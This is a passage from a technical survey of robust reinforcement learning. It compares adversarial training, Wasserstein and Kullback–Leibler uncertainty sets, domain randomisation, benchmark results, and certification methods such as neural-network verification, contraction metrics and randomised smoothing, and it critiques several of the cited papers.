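
Neural-network policies have no Riccati equation, so training algorithms approximate the min-max problem by alternating between two steps. They search for a harmful disturbance or environment with the policy fixed, then improve the policy with that disturbance or environment fixed. The algorithms differ mainly in what the search can change and what limits it.

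### A second network that pushes

In RARL, the method of Pinto and colleagues described earlier, the adversary network does the search. On their simulated robots, it can push only at chosen points, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper or the torso and feet of a cheetah-like runner. The pushes it learns make physical sense. If a pole on a cart is already tilting, the adversary tilts it further. If the cart is moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushes the pole the way the cart is going. The cart then has to speed up more to stay under the pole, whereas after a push the other way it could slow down.

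"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (Pinto et al., 2017) reports results for 50 policies per task, trained from different random seeds. On the cheetah task, the best policy trained with an adversary scored 5,444 and the best trained without one scored 5,093. On the hopper, the scores were 3,590 and 3,614. The adversary made more difference in typical runs and under altered physics. When masses and friction changed at test time, policies trained against an adversary generally kept more of their reward.

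Pinto and colleagues warn that allowing very large forces makes learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always stop the policy from doing its task. Every policy then earns about the same low reward, so the learning algorithm cannot use reward to identify which changes help. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, note that the same problem can arise because the adversary learns faster than the policy. Engineers usually respond by limiting the adversary. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust methods, does this for one version of RARL on a car-racing task. It gives the adversary a warm-up period of 300,000 steps, allows the policy five blocks of updates for each of the adversary's, and switches the force off half of the time.

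### Making the adversary pay for its force

Lee and Lee's method, CoDRA, instead changes the adversary's objective to the ratio of total cost to total disturbance energy. In the point-on-a-line example, an ordinary adversary always pushes as hard as it can, because doubling every gust quadruples the cost. Doubling also quadruples the energy, so the ratio stays the same, and CoDRA's adversary can raise it only by choosing a better pattern of pushes. For k = ½ and a start at the target, the ratio is 1.67 for a single gust and close to 5 for a long steady push.

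Taking the logarithm of the ratio gives a simple update rule. At each update, the adversary follows the gradient of

cost − λ × disturbance energy

where λ is the current value of the ratio. This is the H-infinity opponent from the linear-quadratic case, with a price that resets itself during training. A policy that fails without any push has a high cost whatever the adversary does, so λ is high and the adversary has a reason to push less. The policy's own update keeps its usual direction, and only the step size changes. In practice, neural networks estimate both totals, and the algorithm adds 1 to each to avoid dividing by something close to zero.

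Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on a cart that balances one pole or two linked poles, with 20 seeds per method. After training, they removed the adversary and applied a constant force. With two poles and a force of 4, the CoDRA policy had an average cost of 2.63, against 5.13 for the next best method, RARL. The poles fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA and in 54% to 100% with the other methods. At a force of 6, which is more than the adversary could use in training, CoDRA still had the lowest cost, but the poles fell in 78% of episodes.

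Robustness does not account for all of CoDRA's lead. Even with no force applied, policies trained without disturbances by the same learning algorithm (DDPG, a standard method for continuous control) had about 30 times the cost of CoDRA's, which suggests that CoDRA also learned the basic task more reliably in the 100,000 steps each method had. Training with random pushes and no adversary did better than every other rival for forces up to 2. Averaged over nine combinations of pole masses, its cost was statistically indistinguishable from CoDRA's. With one pole, CoDRA was not the best method on any of the main measures.

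### Training inside a Wasserstein ball

Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, look for the policy with the best worst-case return when, for each state and action, the distribution of the next state may be anything within a fixed order-2 Wasserstein distance of the simulator's. They chose this distance because it allows a model to be slightly wrong all the time or very wrong on rare occasions, but not very wrong often.

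At first, a neural network represented the worst-case transitions. On the cart-pole task, the network produced transitions that changed the pole's angle without changing its angular velocity, which no physical system can do. The adversary therefore now changes only the simulator's physical parameters, such as a pole's length or a torso's mass.

A separate limit for every state and action would mean infinitely many constraints. Abdullah and colleagues limit the average squared distance instead, over states and actions that a random policy visits. This average is still hard to compute, so they replace it with its second-order Taylor expansion. Let φ be the vector of parameters and φ₀ its reference value. The distance and its gradient are both zero at φ₀, which leaves

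½ (φ − φ₀)ᵀ H (φ − φ₀) ≤ ε

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and ε is the squared radius. The allowed parameters form an ellipsoid. If g is the gradient of the policy's return with respect to the parameters, the worst point of the ellipsoid, to first order, is

φ = φ₀ − √(2ε / gᵀH⁻¹g) H⁻¹g

The algorithm estimates g and H by running the simulator with randomly perturbed parameters, so it does not need access to the simulator's internals. It moves φ towards this point, improves the policy there with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, and repeats.

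In the example of the point on a line, averaging the constraint over states allows a larger model error. Let the parameter be the model error d from the small-gain example, which shifts the next-state distribution by d x. With k = ½ and the training coin, x stays within ±2 and its mean square is 4/3. A radius of 0.25 at every state allows |d| up to 0.125. If the same radius limits the root-mean-square distance over the visited states, |d| can reach 0.217, and the distance at x = 2 is then 0.43. The Taylor expansion is exact here because the squared distance is quadratic in d. In a simulator with friction and contacts, it is an approximation.

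In 2020 Hou and colleagues placed the Wasserstein ball around the distribution of the next state. They used duality to replace the worst distribution in the ball with a penalised shift of the next state itself, and built an actor-critic algorithm on the result, in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts future reward. The method resembles that of Sinha and colleagues, whose adversary accounted only for the immediate reward, but here the shift comes from a Bellman equation, so it also accounts for later steps. Hou and colleagues tested the algorithm on the cart-pole task.

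DRAGEN (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) defines its ball over whole environments, such as objects for a robot to grasp. A generative network learns to encode each training environment as a short vector and decode vectors back into environments. The algorithm changes the vectors to increase the policy's cost, with a penalty on the distance moved, and adds the decoded environments to the training set. The policy therefore trains on new objects that look realistic. The radius is a distance between vectors, so its physical meaning depends on the encoder, as with the learned image features discussed earlier.

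### Reweighting and randomising

Domain randomisation draws the simulator's physical parameters, such as mass and friction, from a fixed range at the start of each episode. The policy trains without an adversary and learns to do well on average over that range.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, object that this gives easy and hard settings equal weight. They also object to trained adversaries, because a search over candidate environments can miss a worst case that lies between them. Their method, RAPO, uses a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius ε around the nominal next-state distribution. If V is the value of the next state, the worst-case average over this ball is

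max over η > 0 of { −(1/η) log(average of exp(−ηV)) − ε/η }

so the search over distributions reduces to a search over one number, much as in the Wasserstein case. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The nominal average is 5. With ε = 0.1, the worst case raises the probability of the bad outcome to 72%, and the average falls to 2.8. Using the worst outcome itself, 0, would require ε of at least log 2, about 0.69. A small network learns to predict the best η in each state, because solving for it at every step would be slow.

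In a deterministic simulator, each action leads to exactly one next state, so a Kullback–Leibler ball around that transition contains no other transition distribution. RAPO therefore draws next states from a collection of simulators with different parameters. Within a second Kullback–Leibler budget, it gives more weight to the simulators in which the critic predicts that the policy will perform poorly.

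DR-SAC, a distributionally robust version of the soft actor-critic algorithm, also uses a Kullback–Leibler ball, and it learns from recorded data. Chen and colleagues use the same name for a different method, soft actor-critic with domain randomisation, so their results are not evidence about the distributionally robust version.

### Why training gives no certificate

A certificate needs an upper bound on the worst case, but a trained adversary gives only a lower bound, because a better adversary may exist.

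On the line with k = ½ and gusts up to 1, suppose the adversary has learned to always push against the displacement. The gusts then alternate between +1 and −1, the point swings between −2/3 and +2/3, and the cost per step is 0.56. Any small change to these gusts lowers the cost, so gradient ascent stays there and never reaches a steady push, which costs 5 per step. Reporting the cost under the trained adversary as the worst case would therefore understate it by a factor of nine.

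For a linear system that starts at rest, any disturbance that locally maximizes CoDRA's ratio also maximizes it globally. This need not hold for neural-network policies or nonlinear robots, and Lee and Lee say that their ratio gives no H-infinity guarantee because it describes the adversary they trained rather than the worst possible one. Pinto and colleagues tested their policies more strictly by freezing each one and training a new adversary against it. This can find weaknesses that the original adversary missed, but the result is still only a lower bound on how much the worst adversary could degrade performance.

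With Abdullah and colleagues' method, even the set of environments covered is uncertain. The method averages the distance, which admits environments outside the ball, such as those in the example with d. It also restricts the adversary to the simulator's parameters, which leaves out most of the distributions inside the ball, and its Taylor expansion can err in either direction. The return under the final adversary is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst case over the original ball.

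RAPO computes its worst case by duality. An exact calculation would cover every distribution in its ball, but RAPO approximates this with a finite collection of simulators, a few sampled next states and a learned critic. Kim and Sreenath's error estimate has separate terms for the number of simulators, the number of samples and the error in η.

### A benchmark of 17 robust methods

None of these algorithms has a proof, so the evidence for them is experimental. The largest comparison so far, by Chen and colleagues in October 2026, covers 17 robust algorithms, 6 standard ones and 273 test settings. None of the 17 robust algorithms uses a Wasserstein ball. The closest is RFQI, which trains on fixed data against a total-variation ball.

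Most of the policies were trained in an unchanged simulator and then tested with something changed, such as gravity by 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to about 100 for a strong reference policy. The main comparison uses 14 of the robust algorithms, all 6 standard ones and 220 settings. On average, the robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest shifts but by only 5.1 under the strongest, where people most want robustness, and the scores of both groups fell.

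Some of the lead also comes from the algorithms that the robust methods build on. Chen and colleagues compare each family of methods with all the standard algorithms, and also with the particular algorithms that its members extend:

| Family of robust methods | Gain over all standard algorithms | Gain over their own base algorithms (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in a simulator, with a changed objective or changed observations | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
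| Learning in a simulator, with changed physics or added forces | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Learning from fixed data, with a changed objective | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Learning from fixed data, with altered or adversarially generated data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Learning from fixed data, with a learned model of future states | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

For methods that learn from fixed data, most of the apparent advantage disappears in the fairer comparison, although some of those rows are based on a single method.

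Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended target does not reliably predict where it helps. Soft actor-critic with domain randomisation, which targets physics, did best against changed physics and delays. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that falsifies the observations, did best against changed observations and actions. Each therefore won on its own target. The unexpected wins were on actions and delays, which none of the 17 methods targets, so any winner there had to be designed for something else. ATLA-SA also trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 1 or 2 million for most of the other simulator-trained methods, and it has a memory of the last 100 steps.

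Combined shifts lowered scores much more than single shifts did. On the hopper, Chen and colleagues changed friction, masses and motor strength together and added pushes, noise and a delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds). On an arm that pushes an object, they changed masses, damping, sensor noise, timing and the position of the goal. The best simulator-trained method and the best fixed-data method both scored less than half as much as normal. The delay alone lowered the hopper's score by about two thirds.

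The average score can also hide a failure on another measure. In a test where a robot arm opens a drawer, domain randomisation and a robust method with an explicit safety constraint both succeeded 99.6% of the time. The constrained method kept joint stress within the limit in 84% of episodes, but domain randomisation never did, because its training did not include that limit.

In another test, pixel distance was a poor guide to harm, as in the earlier example of the vanished pedestrian. Chen and colleagues took a large model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images and trained it to insert a battery into a computer mouse. Strong blur cut its performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

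The benchmark describes its shifts by physical parameters and does not convert them into Wasserstein distances. The conversion is easy for a body in free flight, where a 10% change in gravity alters the vertical speed after one 8-millisecond step by about 0.008 metres per second in every state, and a 40% change alters it by about 0.03. Apart from a much smaller change in position, these are the Wasserstein distances between the next-state distributions. A foot that lands slightly earlier can change the next state far more, so a single radius that covers all states has to be much larger.

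### Randomised physics or a learned opponent

Chen and colleagues give the scores of individual methods only in charts. Domain randomisation does best when the physics change, a shift that RARL also targets, but the comparison is uneven. Domain randomisation policies were trained on variations of up to 10% in the same parameters that the tests changed, whereas RARL policies were trained against an adversary that applied forces of 5 newtons to the feet (and, for the cheetah, the torso). The two methods also used different base algorithms.

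Two smaller studies give numbers for both methods and for the same learning algorithm without either. All the figures are errors or failures, so lower is better:

| Test | RARL | Domain randomisation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pole on a cart, no disturbance (cost) | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Same, strong constant force (cost) | 28.5 | 53.6 | 28.8 |
| Same, worst of 15 mass combinations (cost) | 21.9 | 11.8 | 19.4 |
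| Quadrotor with a hanging load, conditions as in training (error, cm) | 8.4 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Same, heavier load and longer cable (error, cm) | 15.2 | 14.6 | 18.2 |
| Same, heavier load and longer cable (crashes) | 25% | 12% | 40% |

In Lee and Lee's pendulum tests (the first three rows), each method did better on the kind of change it had trained on. The masses in the third row lie inside the range sampled by domain randomisation, so that row does not test domain randomisation on anything new. RARL was hardly better than plain training under the force, and worse under the changed masses.

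In Kim and Sreenath's quadrotor tests (the other rows), the load and the cable were outside the training range for every method. Both methods helped, and RAPO did best, with an error of 9.4 cm and no crashes. They computed the errors only from episodes that did not crash, which makes methods that crash often look better. They say that the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes cannot produce rates of 12% or 16% (the rate of another rival). If there were 20 episodes, a policy with a true crash rate of 14% would still have a 5% chance of finishing them all without a crash.

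None of these experiments includes a Wasserstein method. The measurements of Wasserstein training come from the people who proposed each method: Sinha and colleagues, Abdullah and colleagues, Hou and colleagues, and Ren and Majumdar. Abdullah and colleagues report large gains over standard and robust methods in simulated locomotion. They also complain that new methods are rarely tested against other robust methods, and say that RARL outperformed some of its more recent successors when they checked. An independent comparison of Wasserstein training with domain randomisation, on the scale of the RobustRLlib benchmark, would be more useful than another new algorithm.

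### Errors of a kind not seen in training

Policies sometimes cope with changes that no training set or ball contained. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AgentRobustBench* with language models that call software tools, such as a weather service or a database. They altered 199 tasks from existing benchmarks in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure. Across 21 models, typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Duplicate tools with the same name mostly lowered it by 10 to 20 points, runtime errors such as timeouts by about 30, and misleading tool names and descriptions by about 40. Larger models were not consistently less affected.

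They then applied domain randomisation to a 3-billion-parameter model, replacing its roughly 4,000 training examples with altered versions. The alterations were of 16 types, none of which involved runtime errors. The model's accuracy on unaltered tasks hardly changed, while the accuracy gap between unaltered tasks and tasks with runtime errors fell 27%, from 31.5 to 23.1 points.

The types of failure may explain this result. In 1,194 tests with a runtime error, the original model failed 808, giving up without a second call in 380 and making a wrong call in 428. The retrained model failed 702, giving up in 240 and making a wrong call in 462. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the altered examples taught the model to keep trying. Retrying helps when a service times out, but it could do harm when a repeated call has side effects, such as a second payment.

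Another experiment, by Zhou and colleagues, tested how much training on some kinds of change helps with others. They trained only on altered requests and confusing duplicates, then tested on misleading names and descriptions. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. It reached 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included misleading names and descriptions, so training only on other kinds of change gave a little over a third of that gain. Their error margins account for the choice of test items but not the randomness of training, and the tests cover only short tasks.

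### When robust training makes a policy worse

Robust training can also lower performance, both in the training environment and outside it. One baseline in Lee and Lee's comparison mixes every action with 10% of an adversary's action. On the single pole without disturbance, its cost was 8.17, compared with 0.61 for plain training. It also did worse than plain training under the strong force and with the worst masses.

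There is evidence against certified adversarial training for policies that see images. This training adds a penalty to the loss based on a proven limit on how much the network's output can change when each pixel changes slightly. Korkmaz compared adversarially trained policies with ordinary ones on Atari games and found that the ordinary ones kept more of their score under visible changes, such as different brightness, blur or a small rotation. These changes lie far outside the small set that the training covers, so the proofs still hold, but the training made the policies more fragile outside that set.

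In the benchmark, the strongest simulator-trained method that Chen and colleagues tested was ATLA-SA, which also penalises large changes in the policy's output under small changes in its input. It finds the worst input by gradient search, so it has no certificate. Most of the benchmark's tasks also give the policy a short list of positions and speeds instead of an image, and a policy that reads a dozen numbers has fewer irrelevant details to depend on than one that reads thousands of pixels. The two findings may therefore both be right. Someone who trains an image-based policy for a certificate should also compare it with an ordinarily trained policy on changes that the certificate does not cover.

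## Proving a bound for a trained neural-network policy

A trained adversary tries only some disturbances, but a certificate has to hold for all of them. There are broadly two ways to certify a neural network. An engineer with a model of the system can compute bounds on the network's output over whole regions of states. Without a model, the engineer can run many episodes and use statistics to bound how much a change in the inputs could change the results.

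### Bounding a network over a region

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the policy k = ½ keeps the point on the line between −2.5 and 2.5 when gusts are no larger than 1. The claim is true, because the worst next state is 2.5/2 + 1 = 2.25. But a program that is given the policy only as a network has to bound x, the push and the gust separately. x is at most 2.5, the push at most 1.25 and the gust at most 1, so the program's bound on the next state is 4.75. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the claim, because the policy pushes right with force 1.25 only when the point is at −2.5.

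Splitting the interval into smaller pieces fixes this. When x is between 2 and 2.5, the push is at most −1, so the next state is at most 2.5 − 1 + 1 = 2.5. Ten pieces of width ½ are enough to prove the claim for the whole interval. In this method, called branch and bound, the program bounds the function on each piece, splits the pieces where the bound is inconclusive, and stops when every piece passes or it finds a real violation.

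Junnarkar and colleagues use a verifier of this kind, α,β-CROWN, which computes much tighter bounds than the simple ones above and runs on graphics processors. It proves statements of the form "f(x) > 0 for every x in this box". They use it to verify that the region where the storage function V is at most some level ρ is robustly invariant, and that the dissipation inequality holds inside it. They represent an unknown motor error of up to 25% as one more input to the verifier, a number between −1 and 1 that multiplies the largest possible error.

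### Training a policy together with its proof

The test system is the pendulum from the earlier section, a 0.15 kg weight on a 0.5 m arm, with disturbances of up to 0.075 N·m. The policy is a recurrent network with eight ReLU units and two memory variables. The storage function is a quadratic multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, which a second network computes. This makes the function zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any weights, so those properties don't need to be verified.

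The algorithm starts from a policy and a quadratic storage function designed with matrix inequalities. In each round, it draws random states and disturbances and uses gradient descent to search for points that violate either condition. It then adjusts both networks to reduce the violations. An extra loss term lowers V at points around the edge of the region to help enlarge it. When the search has found no violations for several rounds, the algorithm simulates runs from a larger box of starting states and expands the training box to cover the runs that settle.

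After training, the networks stay fixed while the verifier looks for the largest ρ at which it can prove both conditions.

| Method | Certified area (rad·rad/s) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 2 seconds |
| Same policy and storage function, α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 9 minutes |
| Trained storage function, same policy | 10.8 | 36 minutes |
| Trained storage function and policy | 12.5 | 32 minutes |

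The final region is 78 times as large as the one from matrix inequalities. Most of the increase comes from changing the verifier, and training adds a factor of 1.5. With the uncertain motor, the corresponding areas are 0.8, 6.0, 7.1 and 8.1, and the full procedure takes almost two hours. A better verifier could add little, because the gradient search finds violations once the area exceeds about 13.1.

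A few details weaken the proof slightly. The verifier handles only strict inequalities, and the dissipation inequality is an equality at the target, so Junnarkar and colleagues exclude a tiny neighbourhood of the target. The verifier searches a box, which they find by sampling points in the region and adding a margin, so the proof also depends on that margin being large enough. Both gaps look fixable. The reported area counts a pendulum state if any setting of the policy's memory puts the full state inside the region, so a policy that always starts with its memory at zero may have a smaller safe area. The proof covers a model that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, not the continuous motion.

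The main limit is the number of input dimensions. The verifier's input here has five: two for the pendulum, two for the policy's memory and one for the disturbance. Splitting each dimension into ten pieces would make 100,000 boxes, and with twelve dimensions it would make a trillion. A good verifier splits only where it has to, but the computation still tends to grow very quickly with the number of dimensions.

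### A certificate for a four-legged robot

*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) targets a much larger system, a four-legged robot doing a handstand on a moving platform. It uses contraction, which compares two runs of the same system. On the line with k = ½, the gap between two points that meet the same gusts halves at every step. To show that the gap shrinks in a nonlinear system, one may need to measure it with a distance that depends on the state, called a contraction metric. If the gap shrinks at a known rate everywhere, bounded disturbances can push the system only a bounded distance from its intended path.

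The method trains the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and adds a second network to represent the metric. Training penalises states where the gap shrinks too slowly. The metric network takes the full simulated state as input, while the policy takes only the robot's sensor measurements. The metric network is needed only during training.

The penalty applies only to sampled states, so Zinage and colleagues add a theorem meant to extend the guarantee to all states seen in training. The theorem does not work because its proof has a sign error. Contraction at rate α requires that a certain sum, which includes +α, is never positive. The proof replaces every other term with an upper bound on its size but gives α a minus sign.

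In the simplest example, the point moves in continuous time with velocity −½x, so x² decays at rate 1. The correct condition for contraction at rate α is −1 + α ≤ 0, which holds for any rate up to 1. The published condition, 1 − α < 0, accepts only rates above 1, none of which the system achieves. Correcting the sign of α doesn't fix the theorem, because the condition becomes 1 + α < 0, which no positive rate satisfies. Bounding the policy's effect by its size ignores the fact that the policy pushes towards the target.

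Even a correct theorem of this kind would apply to the simulated closed loop, not the physical robot, because it uses the simulator's dynamics. Zinage and colleagues also assume that the state never leaves the region explored in training.

The experiments are still good evidence that the penalty helps. In simulation, ContractionPPO had by far the lowest failure rate of the methods compared, although the paper gives inconsistent numbers. The text reports 10% against 89% for plain PPO, while the table reports 0% against 99%. The physical robot held its handstand inside a circle of radius 0.8 m in winds of up to 9.6 m/s, which were not part of its training.

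### Adding noise to the observations

An engineer who can't verify a network can sometimes certify a noisy version of it. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) consider an attacker who alters the policy's observations but not the true state. The attacker may spread the changes unevenly across observations, but their squares must add up to at most B² over the episode. The defence adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every observation before it reaches the policy.

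This idea came from image classifiers. If a classifier usually gives the right answer when noise is added to an image, shifting the image slightly can't greatly change how often it is right, because the noisy versions of the original and shifted images overlap heavily. The proof compares two Gaussians with the same shape but different centres.

That proof fails when the attacker can adapt. Suppose there are two observations, each with its own Gaussian noise. An attacker who fixes both changes in advance only shifts the joint distribution. But an attacker who waits to see the first noisy observation can choose to change the second only if the noise on the first was positive. Only half of the distribution then moves, so the result is no longer a shifted Gaussian.

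Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting gives the attacker no advantage in the worst case. They first show that an attacker who flips coins does no more harm than the best attacker who doesn't. They then show that no deterministic attacker can beat the bound for one who spends the whole budget on a single coordinate of the first observation. Intuitively, the noise hides a change according to its squared size, and the squares add up to at most B² however the attacker divides them. If an event has probability p under noise alone, its probability under attack is therefore at least

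Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example:

| Success rate under noise alone | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 90% | 61% | 24% | 4% |

The event can be that the total reward exceeds a threshold, such as 10, and combining the bounds for all thresholds gives a lower bound on the expected reward. The engineer estimates the probabilities by running the noisy policy. With 10,000 episodes, the inequality that Kumar and colleagues use guarantees, with 95% confidence, that every estimate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true probability.

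The method needs no model of the environment and no access to the network's weights. Unlike earlier certificates, it also doesn't require the policy to choose the same action at every step as it would without the disturbance. In the video game Pong, for instance, a wrong move while the ball is far away does no harm, but it would invalidate a step-by-step certificate.

Kumar and colleagues tested it on two Atari games with 84 × 84 pixel images and on two small control tasks. In cart-pole balancing and one-round Pong, which takes about 100 steps, the certified reward under any attack was higher than the reward an undefended policy earned under one particular attack. The smoothed policies also did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, although the attack may have been weak.

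The certificates didn't scale to longer games. Kumar and colleagues prove that their bound is the best possible without further assumptions, because in some environments the first observation determines the outcome. A full game of Pong isn't like that, but a black-box bound can't rule out the possibility. Small persistent errors also add up. A sensor error of 0.1σ at every step has a total ℓ2 norm of σ over 100 steps and 10σ over 10,000 steps, which is too large for the certificate to be useful.

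### Better bounds on the return

Later work keeps the noise and improves the bound or the policy. In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) bound the expected return directly instead of using thresholds. They bound how far an attack can shift the distribution of whole episodes, then find the lowest average return over all distributions within that distance of the original. Duality reduces this to a convex problem with two variables, much as it does for a Wasserstein ball, but they measure distance with an f-divergence (a family that includes Kullback–Leibler and total variation). They report higher certified returns than the threshold method and also cover attacks on the actions.

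*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends the bound to a measure that penalises variable returns, (1/β) log E[exp(β × return)] with β below zero. For β near zero, this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The resulting bound gives more weight to bad episodes than a bound on the mean does, but it doesn't guarantee the return of any single episode.

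To simplify the calculation, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. They argue that the first change affects everything afterwards, but this is not a proof. A result by Kumar and colleagues supplies the proof for Gaussian noise. Because it holds for every event, it limits the total variation distance between the attacked and original episodes to 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1, the same limit as for a change to the first observation alone. For B = σ this is 0.38, so a return between 0 and 1 can fall by at most 0.38 on average.

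Li and colleagues also find that training with some aversion to risk usually raises the certified bound, especially against large attacks. On a simulated lunar lander, the bound rose as β in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. A possible reason, seen in a maintenance problem, is that a cautious policy repairs a machine earlier, so a misread state is less likely to change its decision. A policy that is too cautious repairs the machine so often that the costs outweigh this benefit.

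CAMP, the method in *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025), trains a policy directly for a larger certificate. It widens the gap between the predicted value of the best action and that of the runner-up, so that noise or an attack changes the choice less often. Widening the gap directly made the value predictions too high, so a second network learns the values in the ordinary way and the policy imitates its choices. The final certificate still comes from policy smoothing. CAMP certified up to twice the return of the baselines, but it only works when the policy chooses from a finite list of actions. Wang and colleagues also describe a trade-off, in that noise lowers the return even when nobody attacks, and the certified return falls quickly to zero as the attacker's budget grows.

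All of these guarantees are set-based because they cover every sequence of observation errors within a budget. But they bound an average over the noise and hold only with a stated confidence. They don't cover a heavier load or a stronger wind, because those change the true state.

### A Wasserstein bound with a separate term for sampling error

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, certify the average cost when the disturbances in deployment come from a different distribution. Their bound applies to a randomised policy, which draws its parameters from a distribution. Training turns a starting distribution, fixed before anyone sees the data, into a final one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost over every distribution within order-1 Wasserstein distance r of the training distribution is at most

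average cost on the samples + r × L + √( 2 s² (KL + log(n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the cost, s measures how much the cost varies between disturbance sequences, n is the number of sequences sampled, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the final distribution of policies from the starting one. L, s² and the sample cost are averages over the randomised policy.

The proof combines two results. The Lipschitz bound from the earlier section covers the step from the training distribution to any other distribution in the ball. A PAC-Bayes bound covers the step from the samples to the training distribution. The last term of the combined bound grows with how much the data influenced the choice of policy, so it is small for a policy that stayed close to its starting distribution.

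The ball is centred on the true training distribution, although nobody knows that distribution exactly. Its radius therefore only has to cover the shift, whereas the radius of a ball around the samples also has to cover sampling error. This makes a large difference when the disturbance has many components. Herceg and Antunes use disturbance sequences with 22 components, for which halving a concentration radius takes about four million times as much data, while halving their sampling term takes roughly four times as much if KL stays the same.

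For linear systems over a fixed number of steps, with the square root of a quadratic cost, L is the largest factor by which the closed loop can amplify a disturbance sequence, which is the l2 gain over that run. The same L gives a set-based guarantee for disturbances of bounded energy and limits how much the expected cost can rise per unit of Wasserstein radius.

Suppose the point on the line runs for ten steps with k = ½, and its starting position and each gust are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.02. The average cost is about 0.08 and L is at most √5, so a radius of 0.08 adds at most 0.18 to the bound. With 1,000 sampled sequences and 95% confidence, the sampling term is about 0.006 for a policy fixed in advance and about 0.02 if KL is 100. Nearly all of the margin comes from the shift, and more data can't reduce that part.

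Herceg and Antunes test a system with a position and a velocity, also over ten steps, with noise of standard deviation 0.02 and radius r = 0.08. They then shift the mean of the disturbances by an amount within the radius. Spread evenly over the 22 components, the shift could be at most 0.017 in each, a little under one standard deviation. At every dataset size, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, which lacks the r × L term, was too low, while the robust bound held. The policy trained with the robust bound also had a lower cost after the shift. The experiment tests only this one, unusually simple kind of shift.

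The bound requires the engineer to know the covariance of the disturbances if they are Gaussian, because s depends on it, and otherwise a limit on the size of the whole disturbance sequence. The linear model also has to be correct. Herceg and Antunes leave model errors, and quadratic costs without the square root, for future work.

The general theorem also holds for neural-network policies, provided someone can supply L, which is the hard part. If we know only that a policy on the line changes its output by at most ½ per unit of x, the closed loop could multiply the state by 1.5 at each step, so an early gust might grow by a factor of 58 in ten steps. With k = ½, the state actually halves at each step. As in the theorem for the four-legged robot, the bound limits the size of the policy's response but ignores its direction. A verifier could give a better L for a small network, but the limits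 on network size would then apply again.

### Regions that contain most trajectories

*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) combines the two kinds of guarantee without a model. The method uses N independent sampled trajectories to compute one region, such as a ball or an ellipsoid, for each time step. The regions are as small as possible while containing the trajectories, except for a few outliers that the engineer can choose to leave out. A scenario bound then limits the probability ε that a new trajectory is outside its region at one or more steps. The bound depends on N and on how many sampled trajectories are on a region's boundary or outside it.

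They then require the regions to contain every version of a trajectory that an opponent could produce by moving it up to a distance R. ε now limits the probability that a new trajectory can leave the regions even with the opponent's help. If the deployment distribution is within order-1 Wasserstein distance μ of the training distribution, the probability of leaving is at most

ε + μ/R

At most a fraction μ/R of the trajectories can move farther than R, by the same use of Markov's inequality as in the earlier bound on failure probability. Trajectories that move R or less end up outside only if an opponent could have pushed them out, which has probability at most ε. If no trajectory moves farther than R, the μ/R term disappears, so the first guarantee already covers an order-infinity ball of radius R.

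A smaller extra term requires a larger region. Suppose the sampled runs on the line stay within ±2, and μ is 0.02. Widening the region to ±2.2 (R = 0.2) gives an extra term of 10%. Reducing it to 1% requires R = 2, which widens the region to ±4.

Pantazis and Chong simulated a mildly nonlinear system with two state variables over 25 steps, using up to 1,000 trajectories and perturbations of up to 0.03 in each variable. The rate at which perturbed trajectories left the regions was always below the bound. Zonotopes gave tighter regions than balls or ellipsoids but needed more trajectories for the same guarantee.

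To test distribution shift, they slightly changed the means of the starting state and the disturbances and increased the spread by about 5%. They calculated a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.0243. The bound held again, but they do not give R for this test. If R was still 0.03, the extra term alone was 81%. Reducing it to 5% would require R = 0.49, which is about as large as the range of starting states in the first experiment. They acknowledge that the term can become large for bigger shifts unless R changes too, and they plan to build the Wasserstein ball into the optimisation.

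### Assumptions, sizes and outputs

| Method | What it needs | Largest system tested | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junnarkar and colleagues | A model, a limit on its error, and a limit on each disturbance | Pendulum, five inputs to the verifier | A safe region and an l2 gain, for every allowed disturbance |
| Zinage and colleagues | A simulator and limits on the networks' slopes | Four-legged robot (also a humanoid) | Good test results, but no valid proof |
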